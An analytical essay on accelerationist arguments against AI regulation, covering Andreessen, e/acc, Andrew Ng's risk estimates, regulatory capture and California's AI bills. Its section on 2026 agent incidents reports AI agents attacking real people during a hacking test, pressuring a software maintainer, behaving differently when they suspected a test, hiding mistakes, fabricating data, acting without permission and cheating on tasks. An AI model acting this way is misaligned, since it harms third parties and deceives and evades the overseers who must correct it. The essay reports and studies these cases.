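# Accelerationists' fear that governments will overreact to AI risk

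## Who fears government overreaction to AI, and what they fear

Accelerationists want companies to develop artificial intelligence faster, with few government limits. They worry that governments will do too much about AI risk, whereas much of the public discussion starts from the worry that lawmakers will hesitate while companies build systems nobody can control. Accelerationists argue that a government acting on an exaggerated fear can delay new medicines and economic growth for everyone, and leave a powerful technology in the hands of a few approved firms.

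Most of the well-known statements of this view come from three sources. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google, announced in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023 and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made his case in an interview with the Australian Financial Review at the end of October 2023 and in a written statement to the US Senate late that year. Ng fits the group less well because he asks for a fair amount of regulation and does not share e/acc's wider programme, but his attack on licensing for AI became one of the standard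 expressions of the fear.

### What counts as an overreaction

A government response to a risk is an overreaction if the benefits and freedom lost to it outweigh the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let p be the chance of a disaster, H the damage it would do, and r the share of the risk that a rule would remove. The expected harm prevented is r × p × H, and the rule is an overreaction if the loss it causes, L, is larger than that.

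Some invented figures show how much depends on p. Take a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage and a rule that would halve the risk of it. If the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand, the rule prevents $5 billion of expected harm, and a government that spends $20 billion on it has overreacted. If the chance is one in ten, the same rule prevents $500 billion of expected harm and is a bargain. Two people can therefore agree on every detail of a law and still disagree about whether it is excessive. (Lost freedom and human extinction are hard to price in dollars, so in practice nobody can run the sum this neatly.)

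Of the three sources, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* comes closest to this test. In it, Ng asked that efforts to reduce risk "do more good than harm". He also argued that because AI may help people deal with pandemics and climate change, a rule that slows AI down can raise some risks while it lowers others.

A government can err by imposing a rule that does more harm than good, or by failing to impose one that would have been worthwhile. The word "expected" means that both errors are judged by what the government could have known at the time. Home insurance is not a waste just because the house never burns down, and a government that ignored a serious risk was careless even if no harm followed. A government can also make both errors at once. Ng told the senators that Congress and the White House have limited attention for AI, and that alarm about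 extinction might draw it away from risky products already in use.

Accelerationists tend to cite nuclear power as a historical example of overreaction. In the manifesto, Andreessen blamed its stunted growth on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should stay off the market until its makers can show that it is safe. He called the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Ben Thompson, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, from June 2023, argued that nuclear plants have a very good safety record compared with the smog and pollution from other power plants, so the fear of accidents did more harm than the accidents would have done. Thompson thought most countries' responses to COVID-19 had probably also done more harm than they prevented, though he acknowledged that nobody had finished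 adding up the effects.

These cases make it plausible that governments can be too cautious and that voters may not notice, because nobody can identify the person a missing power plant would have saved. They cannot show that AI is another such case. Andreessen conceded part of this in the June essay, writing that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic can form around a legitimate concern.

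### The events of 2023

Verdon announced e/acc months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before the policy fight that made the movement famous. Its first targets were cultural. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, its founders thought the technology industry had lost its nerve, and they chose the name as a jab at effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members had long funded and promoted research on AI risk. Then, in the spring of 2023, respected people in AI began asking governments to act on AI risk.

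The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, though they did not want a halt to AI development in general. They also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large stores of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, among them Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories complained that planning equal to the danger was "not happening", the opposite of the accelerationists' fear that governments will overreact.

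In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. A one-sentence statement released on 30 May, and reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place".

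Andreessen's essay appeared a week later. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reported how he explained the timing to Thompson. "The hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", Andreessen said, and in Brussels too, and demands for new laws had reached the point where he could not let them go unanswered. Shin pointed out that no AI regulation was yet in place, although the European Union had proposed some. So when Andreessen first wrote about this fear, he was objecting to what governments might be about to do, with very little evidence yet that they would do it.

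Andreessen was also objecting to the most drastic proposals then in circulation. He wrote that believers in catastrophe wanted restrictions "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and linked to a TIME essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, objected that Yudkowsky is extremely atypical of AI's critics and that Andreessen had treated an extreme view as the position of the whole camp. That objection is fair in the case of the pause letter, which asked for audits and a temporary moratorium and didn't mention airstrikes. But Andreessen had an argument for connecting the mild proposals to the harsh ones. He wrote that AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses and copy at will,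 so a ban that worked would need something like a world government watching every computer. This argument has force against a permanent, universal ban, but much less against a six-month pause by the handful of companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4.

### Where they part company

Andreessen's programme is the simplest of the three. He thought large AI companies and startups should both be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but that the large companies should get no protection from competition. He warned against a cartel of government-approved vendors, and in the manifesto he listed regulatory capture among his enemies, alongside central planning. Regulatory capture happens when rules made in the public's name end up serving the firms they regulate. He also wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which in this debate usually means open-weight models. A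 model's weights are the numbers set during training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run or alter the model.

Andreessen still wanted government to do a good deal. He accepted that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and he wanted governments to work with companies on defences against them. Otherwise, he thought existing criminal law was nearly enough, with new bans for any new misuse that turned up. He also wanted the state to help American and Western AI dominate the world, including China. But he rejected any slowing of development. He went furthest in the manifesto, where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder.

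Andreessen has a financial stake in the outcome. TIME reported that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. That does not make his arguments wrong, but he had told readers to discount what AI safety researchers say because "They are paid to be doomers", and the same rule would apply to an investor in AI companies. He also had an audience among lawmakers. Axios reported in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had invited him to a forum on AI the week after the manifesto came out.

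Andreessen's manifesto borrows the word accelerationism and lists Beff Jezos and his e/acc co-founder, who writes as bayeslord, among its "patron saints". But Andreessen objects to particular policies and would give the state large tasks, while e/acc objects to central control itself. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argued that no central authority can understand a complex society well enough to steer it, and that markets and free experiment will find better uses for a new technology than any planner. On this view, even a wise and honest regulator would fail. Fortune (2023) summed up the movement's ethics as the belief that pushing technology forward, almost regardless of the consequences, is the only defensible course.

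Accelerationists also disagree about what would count as harm. Andreessen describes AI as a tool that people own and control, with no more desires than a toaster. The e/acc founders expect intelligence to move beyond biology, and say their movement has no particular loyalty to the human body as the carrier of intelligence. Some, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. Someone who would welcome that change will assign H a different value from someone who dreads it, and no evidence about AI will resolve that disagreement.

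Both founders of e/acc have said repeatedly that they support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend; bayeslord called it "valuable work" and reserved his hostility for "apocalyptoids" and the power-hungry. But the musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, told the founders in a public discussion that they were frightening people and causing them to "agitate for government regulation". The New Atlantis recorded this as friendly advice.

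Of the three, Ng differs most from the others, though he sounded close to Andreessen in an interview with the Australian Financial Review. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023) quoted him calling proposals to license AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) reported that in the same interview he called the fear of extinction a "weapon for lobbyists" who want laws against open source. But he also said he favoured thoughtful regulation, and the Senate statement shows what he meant.

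Ng separates a technology from its applications. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application, and a government can far more easily say what it wants from a car than from a motor. He wants the state to regulate AI in medical devices, lending decisions, self-driving cars and social media, with heavier duties on products that reach more people. A chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter requirements than a research project with 100. He wanted Congress to make large platforms open their workings to government agencies, academics and journalists. He also wanted it to give agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology enough money to hire AI engineers and estimate how likely each feared disaster is, whereas Andreessen's plan contains no measures like these.

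Ng opposed regulating the models themselves, especially by size. He objected to compute thresholds, rules that apply to a model once the computation used to train it passes a set amount. He compared them to a rule for motors above a certain horsepower, which he thought made no sense because a bad actor can build a weapon with a small motor or a large one. Musk, responding to Ng's interview, argued that the risk lay in giant computing clusters that cost billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". Ng conceded that one can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones. They therefore disagree about how well size indicates danger, and a person could agree with Musk on that and still accept most of what Ng proposed. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a short August digest of a longer interview, reports that he still accuses a handful of large laboratories of spreading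 fear to shape regulation.

People who fear government overreaction to AI differ among themselves, but they make three main arguments. The first is that people overestimate catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or human extinction, so heavy precautions would do more harm than good. The second is that fear of AI, justified or not, helps large companies obtain rules that keep out their rivals. The third is that government controls tend to grow, so even a modest first rule may eventually do a lot of harm. Any one of these arguments could be true while the others are false. For example, extinction could be a serious danger, and established companies could still use the fear of it to obtain rules that protect their profits without making anyone safer.

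## The argument that catastrophic risk is overestimated

Whether a heavy precaution is an overreaction depends largely on how likely the disaster it guards against is. Accelerationists think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Andreessen argues that people fear AI because they misunderstand what it is, and Ng tried to quantify the danger.

### A panic about a machine

Andreessen writes that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, "a social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, or society, or both. He mentions electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a website that documents past scares. He thinks the fear of AI also has older roots, in the myth of Prometheus and in *Frankenstein*. If people always expect their inventions to turn on them, they would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous.

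An alarm about a new technology is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive. Nobody can work out how often alarms are false from a collection of false alarms. AI also may not be comparable to radio and cars. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attended the same Senate forum as Ng in December 2023. In his *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he told the senators that the general AI systems now on the way are different and that the approach of the last fifty years won't work for them.

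Andreessen's main argument is that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error", meaning that it gives AI a property that things of its kind cannot have. Evolution gave animals drives because they had to compete to survive. A computer program has no such history, so in his view it has no goals, "because it's not alive". *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from the investor Point Nine, nominated that sentence for a prize for the "largest number of questionable assumptions and illogical conclusions" in a small space.

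The most questionable assumption is that only living things pursue goals. Stuart Russell (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a Senate committee two counterexamples. People define checkmate and design algorithms that pursue it, and they tell a navigation app their destination and it finds a way there. Neither program is alive or has to feel anything about the outcome, but assuming that the chess program is trying to win is a good way to predict its next move.

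Andreessen could answer that these goals belong to the people who set them, and Russell agrees that people supply them. But a machine with no malice or will to live can still do damage while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, either because that person specified the goal badly or because the machine pursues it in a way nobody foresaw. Andreessen is right that there's little reason to expect a program to inherit an animal's aggression. His argument works well against the killer robots in films, but not against a very capable program that treats people as obstacles.

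Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who had interviewed Andreessen a few months earlier, made a similar argument in a published reply. He pointed out that the builders of the Chernobyl reactor did not want it to melt down, so people can lose control of a machine they build and own. He also complained that Andreessen had questioned the motives of worried people instead of answering their arguments.

But Patel agreed with Andreessen about a lot. He thought people grossly overstate the risks from misinformation and inequality, and that naively "regulating AI" would probably do more harm than good. In the terms of the earlier formula, p can be large while r, the share of the risk that a rule removes, is close to zero. Someone who rejects everything Andreessen says about the danger can still fear a bad law. (Jacobs is an odder case. He sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone either, and still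 thought Andreessen had given no rational answer to people who do.)

In an August 2025 podcast conversation, Andreessen and Ellis's *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025), Andreessen still described AI as best understood as code. In April 2026 he added a different argument, which his firm, a16z, summarised in *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). He argued that a world of 8 billion people is messy, so the utopians and the doomers both expect change to come too fast. That is a better argument than the one about toasters, but it is about timing and does not rule out a slow catastrophe.

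He also calls the prediction of catastrophe unscientific. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He says believers mostly reply that he can't prove it won't happen. Ng got the same reply, and said he couldn't rule out extinction by AI, just as he couldn't rule out that radio signals from Earth will lead aliens here to wipe everyone out.

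This complaint has some merit. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, and no amount of good news can disprove a forecast that gives no date or warning signs. But researchers can often test parts of a claim they can't test as a whole. They can check whether AI systems stay within the limits people set, whether the systems hide what they have done, and how long their developers take to notice.

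### Ng's one in ten million

In his Senate statement, Ng likewise proposed listing the steps that a disaster would require, estimating the chance of each and multiplying those chances together. He distrusted surveys of expert opinion because people tend to overestimate vivid, unlikely disasters, and he quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how a question about tsunamis fills the mind with images of tsunamis.

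His example covers the next hundred years. One of the world's top AI systems has to go rogue and pick a goal that involves wiping out humanity, perhaps because someone asked it to reduce carbon emissions. Ng put that below 0.1%. The other leading systems then have to miss the rogue or fail to stop it, which he put below 1%. And the rogue has to gain the means to kill every human being, for instance by getting hold of nuclear weapons or manipulating the people who control them. He put that below 1% as well, and the product is

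0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million per century. At that rate, Ng noted, this cause would lead to extinction about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical, a way to illustrate the method, and acknowledged that he had made debatable assumptions. He still believed that the risk was "vanishingly small".

The table compares Ng's figures with two invented alternatives. One multiplies every input by ten. The other keeps his figure for the first step but assumes the later steps are much more likely once a system has gone rogue.

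| | Ng's figures | Each ten times larger | Later steps linked to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top system goes rogue with a lethal goal | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Other systems fail to stop it | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance per century | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 800 | 800,000 | 400,000 |

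The estimate multiplies three guesses together, so raising each one tenfold raises the result a thousandfold. Changing the risk from extinction once in a billion years to once in a million years raises expected deaths over the century from 800 to 800,000, though even the higher risk sounds negligible. If a government values a life at $10 million, a rule that halves the risk is worth up to $4 billion on Ng's figures and up to $4 trillion on the larger ones, not counting the people who would never be born. A legislator can't tell from three guesses, however thoughtful, whether a law that cost $100 billion would be a gross overreaction, as in the first case, or a bargain, as in the second.

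The last column shows a different weakness. Multiplying the numbers is only correct if the second is the chance that other systems fail given that one has gone rogue, and the third is the chance of success given both earlier failures. Ng gave a separate reason for each number and didn't discuss how one step might affect the next. Companies train their models by similar methods on similar data, so a fault that turns one model rogue may also be present in the models that are supposed to catch it. A system able to evade all the others is probably also better than most at getting weapons.

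The link could also run the other way, since a clumsy early failure puts everyone on guard and makes a later one less likely. Ng's estimate also covers only one route to disaster, and he assumed the rogue system would be one of the top ones. Other routes would add to the total, and he recommended estimating them the same way.

### What AI agents did in 2026

When Ng wrote his statement, most people knew AI as a chatbot. Companies now run agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The agents' behaviour provides some evidence about Ng's first two steps.

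Ng justified the 0.1% by arguing that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. He had tested this on ChatGPT by trying, unsuccessfully, to get it to "kill us all" (Thubron, *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*).

A test in July 2026 went worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, set agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its staff had deliberately left internet access on and disabled some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious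 case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI found that telling it the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

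This counts against Ng's first estimate, or at least his reason for it, because a system can evidently know what people want and do something else. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar results in models from other companies, and a shared fault of that sort would link his first two steps. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

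OpenAI's record supports the same conclusion. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. An earlier batch of six included attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). When it announced those six, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

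None of these agents chose a goal that involves wiping out humanity, as the first step of Ng's scenario requires. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on tasks so difficult that the agents cheated. Their behavior still weakens Andreessen's claim that machines have no goals of their own to act on, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's network to pass a test is certainly pursuing a goal, even if that goal is a test score.

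Incidents were also rare. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 47,000. However, a low rate per run is less reassuring as the number of runs grows. At the same rate, a million runs would produce about 20 incidents.

The evidence on Ng's second step is worse for him. He thought a rogue system was very unlikely to go unnoticed, because companies, universities and society at large were getting better at identifying AI risks. In July an OpenAI agent spent days inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, trying to cheat on an internal test. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted one critic who saw signs that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been watching its agents as they misbehaved. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not discover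 or disclose two cases it rated critical until months afterwards. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that agents had made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, in activity going back to mid-May, before outside researchers published an account of it.

AISI did better, containing the activity in its test within about an hour of noticing strange data transfers. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July, according to a passage of the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. Ng also expected AI systems to help catch one another, and to some extent they do. Anthropic used AI agents for its search, although the search missed a batch of records that contained a fourth incident.

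An attempt to kill everyone would be harder to overlook than edits to a wiki, but a system capable of such an attempt would presumably also be better at hiding it. Hiding may also be getting easier. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of its newer model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. Ng's figure of under 1% for the second step therefore now looks too confident. The 2026 incidents provide almost no evidence about his third step, because no agent came near the means to kill everyone, and anyone defending a very low overall estimate should probably rely on that step.

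### Misuse, and who gains from finding flaws

Andreessen shares only one of the common fears about AI, that bad people will misuse it. He argues that the abilities that make AI dangerous in their hands also make it a powerful tool for defending against them. Besides relying on existing criminal law, he would use AI for cybersecurity, protection against biological attack and hunting terrorists. To address worries about fake videos, for example, he would have engineers build systems that let people sign genuine ones cryptographically.

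Criminal law will do little to deter a hostile government or a terrorist who expects to die, so protection depends largely on defenders keeping up with attackers. Ng thought they would. He compared AI's help with biological weapons to its advice on winning an Olympic medal, which is sound but leaves the medal very hard to win. Most of the biologists he consulted seemed to agree that making such a weapon would stay hard even with AI. He also expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would be producing cures cheaply and quickly before a small terrorist group could make a dangerous organism. The warning might come late, though, because a drug, unlike a weapon, has to be safe as well as effective.

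Ng's claim about software also depends on timing. Some people feared that AI would be very good at finding security flaws. Ng replied that if flaws come to light more easily, "the advantage lies with the defender", because programmers patch them quickly. He cited open-source software, which anyone can inspect, as proof.

The argument depends on how quickly fixes follow the discovery of flaws. Finding a flaw protects nobody until a programmer writes a fix and users install it, and in the meantime an attacker with a comparable model can find the same flaw. If AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, attackers could gain for as long as the backlog of unfixed flaws lasts.

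Ng foresaw part of the problem. He warned that a hostile state might use advanced AI against a regional bank that had no comparable AI, and he wanted government to spread good security practice.

### Motors and models

Ng's view of the danger also leads him to favour regulating applications of AI rather than the models themselves. He compares AI to an electric motor, which becomes dangerous only inside particular machines. Governments regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. He argues that a small AI model can give bad medical advice or spread disinformation just as a large one can. He calls a model "essentially a piece of math" while it sits in a company's data centre and no customer can use it yet.

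The analogy fails where a model can do harm without anyone building a product around it. A motor has to become part of a drone before it can attack anyone, whereas a general model may need only an instruction and an internet connection. AISI measured this kind of ability in Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve at all before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

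The July test is an even more direct counterexample, because it took place at the stage where Ng thought a model was just mathematics. An agent under evaluation acted against real people, although no customer was involved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic has acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour of Mythos appeared only once its own staff were using the model under monitoring. Rules that take effect when a company sells a product would have come too late in both cases.

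That doesn't mean governments should license models. An agent can't hurt anyone without internet access and permissions, and a rule about how laboratories run agents internally would regulate use, which is close in spirit to what Ng wants. The Institute for Security and Technology considers testing before release necessary, but would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them as they run and handling incidents well. Ng would probably agree with part of this.

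Ng criticised a White House executive order for using compute thresholds. Supporters can reply that a threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look even if it doesn't measure danger. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary test. Companies also know roughly how much computation a model will use before they start training it, which is an advantage of this approach. Ng's objection is stronger against a threshold that triggers a licence requirement or a ban. It also gets stronger with time, because developers keep learning to get the same abilities out of less computation, so a fixed threshold that captures the most dangerous models of one year will miss equally dangerous ones a few years later.

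## The argument that fear of AI helps large companies shut out rivals

Only companies above a regulatory threshold pay for compliance, so an AI rule can change who competes with whom even if it makes nobody safer. Accelerationists argue that large AI companies know this and use public fear to get rules their rivals can't afford to follow.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The idea is older than the AI debate. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle used the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like the same laws because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The two groups never need to meet. Politicians can publicly repeat the Baptists' respectable reason for a law that also makes money for the bootleggers.

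Yandle wrote the article while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, as he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he concluded that industry and labour want regulators to protect them "from competition, from technological change", and from losses. A carefully built rule can do that while citizens believe it serves only the public.

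Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers are executives who would earn more if the government licensed a few vendors and protected them from startups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to rein in the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008, but those banks are now much larger.

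The Act explains less of the big banks' growth than Andreessen suggests. Part of that growth came before the law, in 2008, when JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual and Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia. His argument fits better with the collapse in the number of new banks after the crisis, but the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least three quarters of that decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking unattractive to newcomers.

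Ng argues that companies that benefited from open research now want to stop rivals from doing the same. In his letter *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), he recalled that his former team at Google Brain had freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that every AI company had gained from research of this kind. In an earlier letter, *Keep Open Source Free*, he wrote that some companies would rather not compete with open source. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he accused big AI companies of arguing that AI is dangerous in order to block free products that compete with theirs. Like Yandle, he distinguishes these companies from sincere believers. He said he respected the honesty of people who really fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them.

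### A cost that doesn't shrink with the company

The argument depends on each of several steps. Sincere campaigners persuade the public that AI needs rules. Legislators don't know how to write them, so they ask the companies that build the most advanced models, and those companies recommend procedures they already follow or can easily add. Compliance requires lawyers, auditors, tests and paperwork, much of which costs about the same whether a company has fifty customers or fifty million. Small companies leave the market or never enter it, and the large ones face less competition.

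Suppose compliance costs $1 million a year. A startup with $10 million in revenue pays 10% of its revenue, which may be more than its whole profit. A company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.01%. The large company could dislike the rule and still gain from it, if the customers it wins from the startup bring in more profit than compliance costs.

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018 and is a good test because most of its duties apply to companies of every size. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside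 companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and analytics. They found that websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU users in the week after enforcement began. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

This is evidence for the accelerationists, with two complications. The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators were scrutinizing most closely. American technology companies had also lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it. Large companies can therefore gain market share from a law they did not want, so a company's lobbying record does not show how a law will affect its rivals.

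### What the California thresholds change

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and California tried to in both of its main AI safety bills. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have come under the bill only if it used a large amount of computation and spent more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought a law aimed at the most expensive models might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

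A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, and companies that train no frontier models have none.

For a company with revenue of $500 million, a compliance bill of $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue. The heavier duties would have to cost $50 million a year to take the 10% that hurt the startup. Any company that trains a model for $100 million has already spent far more than it costs to write a safety framework. The cost of chips and electricity keeps most startups out of this market, and would do so even if California had no AI law.

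Exemptions for smaller companies leave some problems unsolved. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens. Many startups also build on open-weight models released by large companies, so a rule that leads Meta to stop releasing them hurts even exempt startups. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned California's policy advisers that a threshold can become outdated, covering models that no longer deserve attention and missing others that do. It also warned that legislators will probably leave out any way of updating the threshold unless somebody champions one.

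Open-weight developers face a further difficulty, which a revenue exemption doesn't solve for large ones. Once a company publishes its model's weights, it can't monitor users, block them or switch the model off, as it could if it ran the model only on its own computers. If a law made developers responsible for whatever others later did with their models, compliance might be impossible for open-weight developers and merely expensive for everyone else. The accelerationists' concern is strongest here, and it depends more on what a rule requires than on whom it exempts.

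### Who lobbied for what

Most of the largest AI companies had two good chances to support safety laws in California and took neither, which suggests they didn't want such laws as a barrier against rivals.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised it for regulating how companies develop models |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once Newsom had signed it |
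| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then judged that its benefits probably exceeded its costs | Endorsed |

OpenAI's record fits the 2023 version of the argument worst. In May of that year, Altman told senators that he wanted an agency to license the most capable models, which is close to what Andreessen feared. But by 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, OpenAI was proposing that any federal requirements on AI companies be voluntary. In 2026 the company published a plan for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan described preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, in far more detail than the thresholds and measurements that the rest of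 the plan depends on.

Companies can capture policy by getting weak rules as well as strict ones. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry influences it. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. We can't tell from 17 interviews how often any of this happens, but they suggest that specialists had nearly the opposite fear from Andreessen's.

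Most campaign money also supported lighter rules. *The AI's Rulebook Is Up for Sale*, published by The Digital Speaker in early 2026, reported that Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had $125 million. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. The Digital Speaker nonetheless saw Anthropic's donation as a step towards regulatory capture, since safety-minded laboratories could write burdens into law that smaller competitors couldn't afford. The larger sum seems to have achieved little. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly in the midterm elections and the pro-safety groups well, though AI appeared to decide few races.

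Andreessen's firm has stakes in AI startups, and he sat on Meta's board while Meta was fighting SB 1047. Yandle's scheme also fits his side, since e/acc's sincere believers in progress can provide moral cover for investors who profit from light regulation. Andreessen accepted that identifying people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments should be answered on the merits.

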